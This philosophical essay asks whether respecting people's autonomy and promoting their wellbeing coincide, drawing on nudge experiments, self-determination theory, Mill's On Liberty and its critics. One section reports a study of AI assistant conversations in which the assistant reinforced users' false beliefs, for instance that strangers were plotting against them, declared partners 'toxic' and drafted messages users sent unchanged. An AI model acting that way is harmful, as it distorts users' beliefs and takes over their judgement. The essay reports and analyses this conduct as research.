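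The steered woman might give the same questionnaire answers as the well-informed one, just as she might when her sister and the doctor chose for her. If felt autonomy is what improves wellbeing, an adviser who cares only about wellbeing has a reason to move her from the bottom row of the table to the top. Respect mainly concerns which column she is in, but he has no reason to move her from the right-hand column to the left unless the move also changes how she feels.

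The woman who decides freely but feels pressured is also a problem for the convergence claim. She is miserable partly because the decision is hers. Her doctor might make her feel better by pretending that there is only one sensible treatment, so that she no longer has to decide. To respect her, he would have to help in some other way, such as by telling her that plenty of good mothers try the diet first.

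### Experiments with unreal and trivial choices

Psychologists have tested hidden steering on a small scale. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, asked 454 people filling in an online questionnaire whether they would do a longer version, which took five more minutes for no extra pay. When the researchers had ticked the longer version in advance, 61 percent chose it, compared with 45 percent when nothing was ticked. So about a quarter of those who chose it with the box already ticked (16 of every 61) probably did so because of the tick. Yet this group agreed just as strongly as the others with statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself."

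The other groups had no control over the questionnaire's length either. It was the same whatever people answered, as the researchers told them at the end. Before they learned this, the participants rated their autonomy at 3.83 out of 5 on average.

People expect nudges to bother them more than they do. In a further experiment with 1,322 people, some only imagined the question. Those who imagined the ticked box and read an explanation of how it works expected to feel less autonomous than those who imagined a neutral question (*d* = 0.31). An earlier study, *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, found a similar expectation about defaults. But among the people who actually chose, neither the ticked box nor the explanation detectably changed how autonomous they felt. This time the box didn't significantly change their choices either, except among people who remembered seeing it, whose autonomy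 ratings were also no lower. People stood to lose only five minutes, and they might react differently if the box committed them to surgery.

An illusory choice can also have some of the benefits of a real one. In *Don't Always Prefer My Chosen Objects*, people liked an object more when they falsely believed they had chosen it. In *Autonomy in learning*, people remembered objects better when they had been able to choose, even if they did not get what they chose.

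The results for effort are less favourable. Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, had students play a video game in which they shot aliens with "blasters" that they charged by rapidly tapping a key. In some rounds the students chose between two blasters, but both came from the same effort category, so choosing could not reliably save them any work. The 34 students in one experiment succeeded in 94.2 percent of these rounds and in 95.0 percent of the rounds where they had no choice. They also did not come to like the blasters they could choose between any better. Another experiment, with 33 students and some blasters that were harder to charge, gave the same result.

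The game was easy, so there was little room for improvement. The students also played dozens of rounds, which gave them time to notice that their choices made no difference. When Sullivan-Toole and colleagues added rounds with a real choice between an easy blaster and a hard one, they concluded that real control did improve performance, and that the fake choices became motivating once students associated them with real ones. A doctor could try to manipulate patients in the same way, by offering an occasional real choice so that the fake ones motivate them.

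Other researchers have tested choices that are real but trivial. In *Choose to Move*, Lewthwaite and colleagues (2015) let people who were learning a motor skill make choices unrelated to the task. As Carter and Ste-Marie (2017) describe the results in *Not all choices are created equal*, people who chose the colour of their golf balls, or which picture to hang in the laboratory, later did better on tests of learning. Attempts to reproduce this benefit have had poor results. In *Autonomy Support via Instructionally Irrelevant Choice Not Beneficial for Motor Performance*, some of the 128 participants chose the colour of the flights on their darts, and it did not help them. *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* tested golf-ball colours again with 56 people and found that the choice had only a trivial effect.

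These experiments mostly measured skill, liking and memory. An, Lewthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Choice of Practice-Task Order Enhances Golf Skill Learning*, also measured mood. They found that golfers given a small choice during practice felt more positive and putted more accurately, but that choice was real. None of these studies followed people for months to see whether an illusion of control is as good for them as real control.

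### Preferences that adapt to bad circumstances

A person may be content to have no say because she has never had one. Philosophers and economists call preferences like hers adaptive. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who, after long poverty or oppression, have learned to want very little. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said that their health was poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

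Adapted preferences are less of a problem for self-determination theory than for a theory on which welfare consists in getting what one wants. Deci and Ryan hold that autonomy is good for people whether or not they want it, so a wife who has stopped wanting a say in family decisions may still be worse off without one. But adaptation can also affect how people answer questionnaires. When the widows described their own health, most did not complain. A woman who expects wives to obey may sincerely say that she feels free, because her husband allows her a little more than her father did.

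Accounts of autonomy based on endorsement have the same weakness. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy argue that if oppression or manipulation has shaped a person's desires, it may also have shaped her judgement of those desires. Asking her to judge that judgement does not help, because the same doubt applies to each further judgement.

Some philosophers respond that whether the wife is autonomous depends on how she came to hold her values, not just on whether she holds them now. Others say that someone who lives under another person's command is not autonomous, however freely she entered the arrangement. On that view the wife is not autonomous, but neither is a nun who thought for years before taking a vow of obedience. As the encyclopedia points out, this requirement risks reserving autonomy for ways of life that the philosopher approves of.

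A clinic that can offer only one treatment might be tempted to make its patients feel freer by never mentioning that other hospitals offer three. The clinic might then score well for autonomy support on the usual questionnaires.

### Whether people find out, and whether they reflect

Self-determination theorists' best reply is that people usually discover hidden control. A patient may meet someone who was managing well without tablets, or a friend may ask the assistant the same question and get a different answer. The patient then feels used, and she may stop trusting good advice along with the bad. On this view, the steered woman's contentment is real but fragile, and an adviser who cares about her long-term wellbeing will not risk it.

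How strong a reason this gives him depends on the odds. Suppose that steering her would leave her *b* points better off on some wellbeing scale than advising her openly, that she has a probability *p* of finding out, and that finding out would cost her *c* points. Steering then raises her expected wellbeing if

$$b > p \times c$$

If steering gains her 5 points and discovering it would lose her 20, steering benefits her on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. Nobody has measured these quantities for medical advice. But the chance of discovery should be high for a family doctor who tells many small lies over twenty years, and it could be very low for an assistant that leaves a few facts out of a single conversation. The students with the blasters had dozens of chances to learn that their choices were empty, while a patient may choose a treatment only once.

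Wachner and colleagues' results do not fully test this reply, because the researchers explained the ticked box while people could still untick it and take back control. Finding out weeks later, when it is too late to change the choice, may feel much worse.

The theorists can also say that the steered woman has not fully endorsed the tablets. In the theory, people fully integrate a goal only by thinking about how it fits with their other values, so a decision she slid into without thinking does not qualify. This reply answers some cases of steering, such as a default she never noticed. It works less well when her information is false or incomplete, because she might reflect carefully for a week on the facts the assistant selected for her and conclude that the tablets fit everything she cares about.

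A theorist could respond by asking whether she would still endorse her decision if she knew how she had come to make it. This is a good test, and close to Dworkin's procedural independence, but the psychologists' questionnaires do not include it. The trials and surveys link wellbeing to feeling autonomous, so they cannot show whether passing this stricter test adds to wellbeing. Some people who were steered would pass the test anyway, because they would still be glad of the influence after learning about it. Whether someone has still wronged them is a question about their rights, and researchers cannot answer it by measuring their feelings.

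### Conversations with an AI assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often people notice. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Deferring to someone does not count by itself.

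A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships (around 8 percent) and health (around 5 percent) than about software (under 1 percent). In the severe cases, Claude told people that strangers really were plotting against them, declared partners "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that people seem to have sent word for word.

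People tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. The ratings changed when there were signs that harm had actually happened, but only for some kinds of harm:

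| Signs in the conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Below average |
| The user had made a value judgement that was not really theirs | Below average |

Some people did find out, and after sending messages that Claude had drafted, they wrote things like "it wasn't me". But the low ratings for these conversations partly reflect how the researchers chose them, which was often by looking for regret. People who regretted a message but never came back to say so are not counted. Most of the people with false beliefs kept believing them and stayed pleased, which makes them the closest real match for the woman who is content under hidden steering. Theirs was also the more common harm in the main sample, at 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720), compared with 0.018 percent (about 270)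 for actions.

The match is imperfect. Claude was not carrying out a plan to steer anyone, and Anthropic stresses that these users asked for verdicts and scripts and could have ignored them. Many may have kept actual control and used it badly, or wanted to hand a decision over. A thumbs up is also a poor measure of wellbeing, since it records approval in the moment rather than how the person is doing a month later. The higher ratings also do not show that disempowerment itself pleased these users, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

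Ratings still matter because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies so that an assistant can be trained to produce high-scoring ones. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the model scored highest. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies chosen at random. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that a developer who wants an assistant to leave people in control has to train it directly to do so.

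## Mill's argument that liberty and happiness go together

Psychologists mostly measure whether people feel free, whereas John Stuart Mill cared about whether others let them decide, and he thought people would be happier if allowed to. In *On Liberty*, he argues that society may compel a competent adult, by law or social pressure, only to prevent harm to others. A man's own good justifies "reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him", but not forcing him or making him suffer if he refuses.

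As a utilitarian, Mill judged actions and institutions by how much happiness they produce. He declined to appeal to "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility", so he had to show that people are happier when society leaves them free.

Mill's argument differs somewhat from the convergence claim because he defends a rule for a whole society, and a rule can be worth keeping even if a few people would do better without it. Some of the benefits he describes also go to other people, who can learn from those who try new ways of living. A doctor who cares only about his patient's welfare has no reason to count what strangers might learn from her diet. But Mill also gives three arguments that liberty benefits the person who has it: she knows her own good best, choosing develops her abilities, and living in her own way is part of what makes her life go well.

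### Who knows best

Mill argues in chapter 4 that each person cares and knows more about their own wellbeing than anyone else does. Unless they are strongly attached to a man, other people have only a "trifling" interest in how his life goes, and they know far less about his feelings and circumstances. When society overrules him, it has to rely on generalizations, which may be false, or true of most people but not of him.

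The public may not even be aiming at the individual's good. Mill's examples include the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power, and the many American states that had prohibited alcohol. He thinks the majority's opinion on purely personal matters is "quite as likely to be wrong as right".

A little arithmetic shows where this argument is strong. Suppose that interfering with someone's decision makes her *g* points better off if the interferer has judged her good correctly, and *h* points worse off if not. Suppose it also costs her *k* points either way, in resentment or lost practice at deciding. If the interferer is right with probability *q*, interfering benefits her on average only if

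$$qg - (1 - q)h - k > 0$$

If *g* and *h* are both 10 and *k* is 3, the interferer has to be right more than 65 percent of the time. A public that is right half the time falls well short of that, but a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time exceeds it.

Mill can answer that specialists can usually pass on what they know. A doctor can explain in ten minutes what high blood sugar does to the eyes, but the woman with diabetes would need much longer to tell him how she feels about daily tablets, what else she has to cope with and how much risk she will accept. So once he has advised her, she is often better informed than he is. This answer doesn't help with people who understand the facts and still make choices they bitterly regret.

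Self-determination theory gives this argument little support. The health trials did not test whether people who decide for themselves decide better. The theory also conflicts with Mill in one respect, because Deci and Ryan believe that people need autonomy whether or not they value it. If they are right, a psychologist may know something about a person's good that the person does not.

Mill also predicts that people of independent character will "infallibly rebel" if others try to force them to be prudent. In the experiment on social distancing, a controlling message did provoke defiance, but only a little on average.

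### Choosing as exercise

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill compares judgement and self-control to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. Someone who plans her own life has to observe, predict, decide and stick to her decision, while someone who lets others plan it needs only to imitate. Mill accepts that other people might guide a man along a good path without his using any of these abilities, but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" For the same reason, he wants citizens to serve on juries and run local affairs, even where officials would do the work better.

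Self-determination theory could support this argument better than Mill's other two, because this one is a claim about causes, and Deci and Ryan also believe that people need autonomy to develop well. But Mill predicts better judgement and a stronger character, while the trials measured things like mood, smoking and blood sugar. Researchers could test his prediction by checking whether patients who had made their own treatment decisions were better at judging an unfamiliar treatment a few years later.

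Mill's argument also requires people to make their own choices. A child who happily works on the puzzles her mother picked may feel autonomous, but she gets no practice at picking them.

However, people make thousands of decisions, and taking away one of them still leaves plenty of practice in choosing. A seat-belt law is unlikely to weaken anyone's judgement, while an addictive drug might weaken it greatly. The argument therefore supports broad freedom, but not a ban on all paternalism.

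Mill also thinks that some compulsion improves people. He says that holding them to strict rules of justice develops their concern for others, whereas restraining them merely because others are displeased "develops nothing valuable" except the strength of will to resist. The second claim is plausible for arbitrary prohibitions, but a paternalist can have good reasons and explain them. If compulsion can teach people fairness, Mill needs to explain why it could never teach them prudence.

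### Living in one's own way

Finally, Mill argues that individuality is itself an element of wellbeing. He writes that if a man has a reasonable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself.

Mill may mean that people's own choices usually suit them. He then compares lives to coats and boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. But a good tailor can make a coat that fits, so on this reading a perceptive enough adviser could plan someone's life for her. Or he may mean that a life is better partly because the person living it has shaped it. This reading fits his complaint that most people see no "intrinsic worth" in individual spontaneity. No adviser could give her this benefit by choosing for her, though other benefits, such as many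 more years of healthy life, could still outweigh it.

The psychologists' evidence does not bear on this second reading, because no trial can show whether living in one's own way is part of a good life or only a cause of one.

Mill's idea of happiness also differed from the one behind most wellbeing scales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he held that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if people who know both would choose it even if it came with more discontent. He had in mind pleasures that use our higher faculties. In Mill's view, a woman who agonizes over her own treatment might therefore have a better life than one who cheerfully leaves it to her doctor, though she would score lower on a mood questionnaire.

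### Coercion and tone of voice

Even if self-determination theory is entirely correct, it does not establish Mill's principle, because Mill objects to compulsion and the psychologists study how people give guidance. The table compares Mill's principle with the theory on things that someone might do for another person's own good.

| Action | Mill's principle | Self-determination theory |
|---|---|---|
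| Giving reasons and options | Allows it | Recommends it |
| Urging her to change after she has refused | Allows it | Advises against it as pressure |
| Telling her she is a fool | Allows it | Advises against it as shaming |
| Banning alcohol, but explaining why and acknowledging people's objections | Forbids it | Favours the explanation, and allows that people may come to endorse the ban |
| Deceiving her | Condemns it | Expects harm if she finds out |

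Mill says people may press unwanted advice on someone, and he wishes they would point out one another's faults more freely than politeness permits. They may also avoid a reckless man and warn their friends about him, as long as they are not doing it to punish him.

Mill would still object to the assistant that refused to write a meal plan until the woman filled her prescription. He says people may withhold optional favours from someone whose habits they dislike, "except those which tend to his improvement", and a diabetic's meal plan is clearly one of those exceptions.

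A doctor who shames his patient may therefore respect her liberty in Mill's sense while ignoring what psychologists have learned about motivation. A government could also restrict people's liberty while applying that research, for example by writing a sympathetic leaflet about a law that leaves them no choice.

### Mill's exceptions

Mill's principle does not cover children or others who still need someone to look after them. Critics might reply that some adults are no better at running their own lives. Mill answers that society controls everyone's upbringing and has itself to blame if many people grow up unable to act on reasons. Even if that criticism of society is fair, it doesn't show that leaving such adults alone is good for them.

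Another exception, in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, concerns a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and then let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. The woman with diabetes is in the second situation, because high blood sugar may or may not damage her eyes and her doctor has plenty of time to warn her.

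Mill also thinks the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone because a choice is evidence that the person wants, or can at least bear, what he has chosen, and because people are usually best at looking after their own good. A slave can no longer choose, so his staying is no evidence that he is content. Mill adds that nobody can be "free not to be free".

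Mill admits that this reasoning has "far wider application". If protecting people's future freedom justifies interfering now, it might also justify banning addictive drugs. Mill can partly answer this objection by pointing out that refusing to enforce a contract is not the same as forbidding the arrangement. The man may keep serving his master for as long as he likes, and the law only ensures that he can leave.

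Mill's most widely condemned exception to liberty is for whole peoples. Mill, who spent most of his career at the East India Company, says despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement and achieves it. He thinks liberty suits only societies that free discussion can improve. He also claims that custom rules "the whole East" and that China had stood still for thousands of years.

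The psychologists' evidence doesn't support this exception. Their surveys linked autonomy to wellbeing in very different cultures. The surveys don't measure political liberty, but they make it harder to believe that whole peoples have no use for autonomy. The exception also shows the danger of making liberty conditional on maturity when those who want to rule decide who is mature.

### Whether compulsion can do people good

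The judge James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill's principle in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Stuart Warner explains in Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993) that Stephen was a looser kind of utilitarian who valued liberty only as a means to society's wellbeing. Stephen compared liberty to a hole in a water pipe, whose proper size depends on what the water is for. He wanted to weigh the advantages of compulsion and liberty "in particular cases". He also thought that without fear of other people's disapproval, most people would lead idle and aimless lives.

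Stephen was right that compulsion sometimes does people good, and seat-belt laws are a modern example. Mill can accept this because his claim is about the overall balance of good and harm. He says that the mistakes people make when left free are "far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain" them. He and Stephen disagree about whether governments and neighbours can be trusted to pick out the cases in which compulsion helps.

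Stephen himself accepted a blanket rule on privacy. He wanted law and public opinion to respect it "in all cases whatever", and compared regulating love or friendship by force to using tongs to remove an eyelash from someone's eye. His reason, that force is too clumsy an instrument, is close to Mill's own. He can still argue that Mill's rule covers too much, but he cannot consistently argue that a utilitarian should weigh every case separately.

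The psychologists' research is some evidence against Stephen's prediction of idleness, since people can stop smoking or keep up treatment without anyone shaming them. But every participant in those trials grew up among people whose disapproval they had learned to fear, so we can't tell from the trials how people would behave if they had never faced such disapproval.

### The settled middle-aged man

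The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a more psychological objection in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He thought Mill assumed everyone had the mind of a middle-aged man whose desires are settled and who knows what makes him happy. But people often choose without thinking, follow passing desires or give in to subtle pressure. Hart was therefore more willing than Mill to let the law protect people from themselves, for example by restricting the sale of drugs.

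This is a serious problem for the argument that people know their own good best, but it doesn't fit everything Mill wrote. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, he complains that most people have hardly any desires of their own, because it never occurs to them to want anything except what is customary. He also recognizes that sellers stimulate people's desires in order to profit. In chapter 5, he calls the drink trade's interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justifies restrictions on the sellers, but he rejects taxes whose only purpose is to make drink harder to buy.

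Another problem for Mill is that he describes conformists as having no desires of their own, and such people seem unlikely to be the best judges of their own good. He could reply that they have better access to the relevant facts than anyone else and need practice using it. This reply justifies letting a timid person choose her own career, but it only weakly supports letting her experiment with heroin.

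### Whether the ban has to be absolute

In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defends Mill's absolute ban on paternalism by distinguishing freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. Stopping someone from taking an addictive drug may give her more freedom later, but it always reduces her autonomy, because someone else has made her decision. Arneson also argues that a voluntary choice need not be rational. An impulsive decision can express a person's settled character, so critics like Hart can't dismiss a choice as involuntary just because it was hasty or unwise.

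This explains why interference can wrong someone even when it benefits her, but it does so by treating autonomy as a right, and Mill said he would not rely on rights that are independent of utility. Arneson also argues, closer to Mill's own reasoning, that individuality can flourish only if the ban has no exceptions. That is hard to believe, since many countries have seat-belt laws and prescription rules and their citizens still live in very different ways.

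Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, thinks Mill had separate grounds for liberty in general and for the absolute ban. On Turner's reading, the value of developing one's abilities supports free discussion, social diversity and a strong presumption against interference. The ban depends on the claim that a competent adult is always more likely than anyone else to judge their own good correctly. Turner believes Mill could give up both this claim and the ban in the light of modern psychology and behavioural economics, while keeping his defence of diversity.

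Turner's evidence includes two other absolute rules that Mill defended in the same way. Mill thought local authorities should decide purely local matters and "civilized" countries should not interfere in one another's internal affairs, in both cases because outsiders know too little.

The separation may be too neat, because when Mill says that the harm of constraint outweighs people's mistakes, he could be counting the damage to their abilities as well as the risk that the interferer is wrong. Research on bias also doesn't show by itself that someone else should decide, since officials and doctors have biases too. But if Turner is broadly right, the ban on paternalism is only as secure as the claim about who judges best. The same concern for competence led Mill to propose extra votes for educated people. In medicine, the argument would leave the decision about the tablets with the woman only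 as long as nobody else could judge her good more reliably. This is why Gerald Dworkin thought that a utilitarian ban on paternalism would always depend on the evidence.

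## Why a duty based on wellbeing evidence is fragile

Gerald Dworkin noticed that Mill was stricter about paternalism than about most other things. Mill allowed exceptions to the rules against lying and breaking promises, and he asked only that supporters of government interference in the economy make a strong case for it. Dworkin thought a consistent utilitarian would have to treat paternalism the same way. Utilitarians can object to paternalism only when it fails to produce the most good, and the facts might turn out either way. This supports at most a presumption against paternalism, which Dworkin thought would be fairly weak given how people actually make decisions.

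The contingency objection applies to anyone who derives a duty of respect from findings about wellbeing, such as a doctor who lets patients decide only because he has read that they do better that way. His duty lapses if he meets a patient who does better under pressure, or if new research changes what he should believe about patients in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his position the "benefit view" of why autonomous choices deserve respect. The objection doesn't affect the "authority view", which the encyclopedia describes as dominant, because on that view people are entitled to decide for themselves even if they decide badly.

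### People the average hides

The best evidence on how much individuals differ in how they respond to autonomy support comes from research on parents. In *Universal ingredients to parenting teens* (Bülow, Neubauer and colleagues, 2022), 159 Dutch teenagers rated a parent's behaviour and their own mood every day for 100 days. In 92 percent of families, the teenagers tended to be more cheerful on days when the parent seemed more supportive of their autonomy, and in 91 percent they tended to be less sad, angry or afraid. Only one family showed a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

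This is good news for the convergence claim, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable minority of exceptions. In most families the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The statistical method also pulls each family's estimate towards the average, which can hide exceptions. Another way to estimate their number is to look at how widely the effects varied. The standard deviation was 1.02 times the average effect for cheerfulness and 1.28 times for bad moods. If the effects follow a bell curve, the shares of families in which more support goes with a worse mood are

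$$\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{1.02}\right) \approx 0.16 \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\left(-\frac{1}{1.28}\right) \approx 0.22$$

The effect would be reversed in about one family in six for cheerfulness and one in five for bad moods, though most of these reversals would be small. The diary comparisons were also between more supportive and less supportive days, so they don't show that anyone does better under pressure.

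Boele, Bülow and colleagues (2023) found in *The direction of effects between parenting and adolescent affective well-being* that more autonomy support predicted, on average, a slightly more cheerful next day in the same families. But the direction of such effects differed between families, and they warn that advice based on averages might harm families that the average describes badly. *Like No Other?*, which modelled 127 families separately, found no link between parenting and mood that most of them shared. Autonomy support and cheerfulness went together on the same day in 17 families, but the method leaves out weak links, so many of the others may have had a weak one.

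Psychotherapy patients differ too. *Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network* describes a meta-analysis of 1,208 patients by Beutler and colleagues. Patients inclined to resist a therapist's recommendations did better with less directive therapists, while less resistant patients did better with more directive ones. This suggests that no single style is best for everyone, though it isn't evidence for pressure either, since a directive therapist can still explain her reasons and accept a refusal. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* suggests that the same guidance may feel helpful to one patient and controlling to another.

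So nobody has shown that a minority does better under pressure, and nobody has ruled it out.

### When a welfare maximizer should apply pressure

Suppose such a minority exists and guidance affects welfare as follows. The numbers are invented and already account for any resentment that pressure causes.

| | Supportive guidance | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | 10 | 8 |
| A minority | 4 | 9 |

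An adviser who cares only about welfare doesn't know which group the woman with diabetes belongs to. If the chance that she belongs to the minority is *p*, her expected welfare is

$$\text{with support: } 10(1-p) + 4p = 10 - 6p$$

$$\text{with pressure: } 8(1-p) + 9p = 8 + p$$

Pressure is better for her on average when 8 + *p* is greater than 10 − 6*p*, which means

$$p > \frac{2}{2+5} \approx 0.29$$

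The 2 is what someone in the majority loses by being pressured unnecessarily, and the 5 is what someone in the minority gains. The adviser should therefore pressure her if the chance that she is in the minority exceeds 29 percent, even if she probably does better with support. Doctors use similar reasoning when they have to treat someone before they are sure of the diagnosis. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment is worth its risks.

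Better predictions can give the adviser reason to pressure more patients. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, of whom 200 belong to the minority. If he can't tell them apart, each has a 20 percent chance of belonging to it, so he supports them all. Then researchers develop a questionnaire that picks out 150 of the 200, along with 40 of the other 800 by mistake. Each patient it picks out has a 150 in 190 chance, or about 79 percent, of belonging to the minority, so he should now pressure all 190. The 150 gain 5 units each and the 40 lose 2 each, for a net gain of 670. With a perfect questionnaire, he would pressure all 200 patients in the minority.

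This depends on the minority being fairly small. If it made up 40 percent of patients, an adviser without a questionnaire should pressure everyone, and one with a good questionnaire could spare most of the patients who didn't need pressure.

Lawmakers can't easily act on predictions about individuals. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, notes that even an all-knowing official couldn't practically set a different rule for each car buyer. The law has to require airbags in every car or in none, so it will harm many people even if it helps many others. A doctor or an AI assistant advises one person at a time and can treat each person differently.

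### Findings that could change

A small revision to the averages could change what the adviser should do. Suppose new trials showed that unnecessary pressure lowers the wellbeing of people in the majority by 1 unit instead of 2. The threshold would fall to 1/6, or about 17 percent. Each of the 1,000 patients has a 20 percent chance of belonging to the minority, so an adviser without a questionnaire should then pressure all of them, even though 800 would still be better off with support.

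A new trial could find that some kind of pressure improves patients' wellbeing even if the earlier trials were right. Those trials tested only existing kinds of pressure, and someone may invent a kind that patients mind less. Deci and Ryan would reply that autonomy is a basic need, so its benefits are about as stable as human nature. That makes a complete reversal of the evidence unlikely. But competence and relatedness are needs too, and a new kind of pressure might help patients meet those needs so well that they would be better off overall.

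Research has already weakened one of Mill's factual premises, that people are the best judges of their own good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in The New York Review of Books that outsiders may know the risks of a choice better than the person making it, because people tend to be too optimistic about themselves. He generally prefers nudges to compulsion, but in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* he concedes that very strong evidence might lead supporters of nudges to accept bans.

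### Following a firm rule

A defender of convergence can reply that advisers should never apply pressure, because they will make mistakes when they try to identify the minority who benefit from it. A doctor who finds a patient exasperating may easily persuade himself that she needs a push. If his hunches are no better than chance, each patient he pressures still has only a 20 percent chance of being in that minority, and loses 0.6 units on average.

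A firm rule might also help patients trust him. They may tell him more if they know he will never use it against them. Using the questionnaire gains 670 units across 1,000 patients, so if knowing that he sometimes applies pressure left each patient more than 0.67 units worse off, he would do better to stop using it.

These are good reasons for most doctors to follow the rule today, but they depend on how accurate advisers are and how much patients mind, both of which could change. An adviser using a well-tested questionnaire, for example, may judge more accurately than one relying on a hunch. And patients can't lose trust over a policy they never discover, so an adviser who cared only about welfare might keep his exceptions secret instead of giving them up.

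Dworkin proposed practical rules of this kind for lawmakers. Those who want a paternalistic law must produce strong evidence of the harm it would prevent and choose the least restrictive way of preventing it, even if that is expensive or inconvenient. These rules would block many bad laws, but they would still allow a paternalistic law when the evidence is good enough.

### Counting autonomy as part of welfare

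Another reply is that the numbers in the example leave something out. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, assumes that living autonomously makes people better off in one respect, whatever their attitude to it. If so, pressure has a cost even for a patient who doesn't mind it. Suppose this cost is *a* units. People in the majority then lose 2 + *a* from pressure, people in the minority gain only 5 − *a*, and the threshold becomes

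$$p > \frac{2 + a}{7}$$

If *a* is 3, the threshold rises to 71 percent. That protects many more people, but not the 190 whom the questionnaire picks out. If *a* is 5 or more, pressure is never worth it in this example. But if pressure gained people in the minority 50 units instead of 5, before counting the loss of autonomy, the 7 would become 52, and the threshold would be only about 13 percent even with *a* at 5.

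How much a restriction reduces autonomy also depends on the decision. Dworkin contrasts a seat-belt law, which barely affects what anyone can do, with a ban on mountain climbing, which might take away something central to a climber's life. Arneson defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism in 1980, but later came to think that autonomy is an important part of a good life that other things can outweigh. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), he agrees that being ordered about does not make for a good life, but says that "a hard coercive shove away from the bad" can sometimes improve anyone's life.

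Some philosophers give a person's own values a larger role in wellbeing. Will Kymlicka holds that imposing values on someone who doesn't endorse them never makes her life better. James Griffin held that getting what a better-informed version of you would want benefits you only if you actually want it. Thomas Hurka distinguished the claim that a good thing is worth less to someone who doesn't endorse it from the claim that it is worth nothing to her. Only the second claim could rule out trade-offs altogether, and he found it implausible.

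Arneson rejects it too, with an example that *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) recounts. Samantha writes an excellent poem but thinks it is worthless because she has picked up a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks the poem makes her life better anyway. The 2026 paper proposes a compromise, in which something good counts towards a person's welfare unless that person would reject it after careful reflection.

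None of these views gives the woman with diabetes much protection from pressure. She may hate being pressured into taking tablets, but she wants to keep her eyesight. If the pressure saves her sight, she has gained something she endorses and would be unlikely to reject on reflection.

### Giving autonomy very great weight

A defender could instead say that autonomy matters far more than comfort or health. Dworkin suggests something like this for laws when he writes that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. Taken literally, this would raise the threshold to two-thirds, but the patients identified by the questionnaire, at 79 percent, are still above it.

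A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite weight given to autonomy. An infinite weight would stop the adviser from trading autonomy for health, but it would also rule out even a seat-belt law that saved thousands of lives.

It would also still allow him to restrict her autonomy now so that she has more of it later. Dworkin finds in Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts the principle that paternalism can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the same person. Losing her sight would limit what the woman can do for the rest of her life. Suppose pressure reduces her autonomy by 3 units this year but prevents a loss of half a unit in each of the next 20 years. An adviser who cared only about her autonomy should then pressure her, because doing so prevents a loss of 10 units and causes a loss of 3.

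To avoid this result, he would have to stop treating autonomy as something to maximize and accept that the decision is hers, even when overriding it would give her more autonomy in the long run. Measuring her welfare could not establish that the decision is hers.

### Accepting the exceptions

Some philosophers accept that whether paternalism is wrong depends on the facts, and conclude that some paternalism is right. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, wants governments to ban cigarettes, limit restaurant portions and make people save more. She argues that people reason too badly to reach their own goals unaided, and that education and incentives don't help enough. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked.

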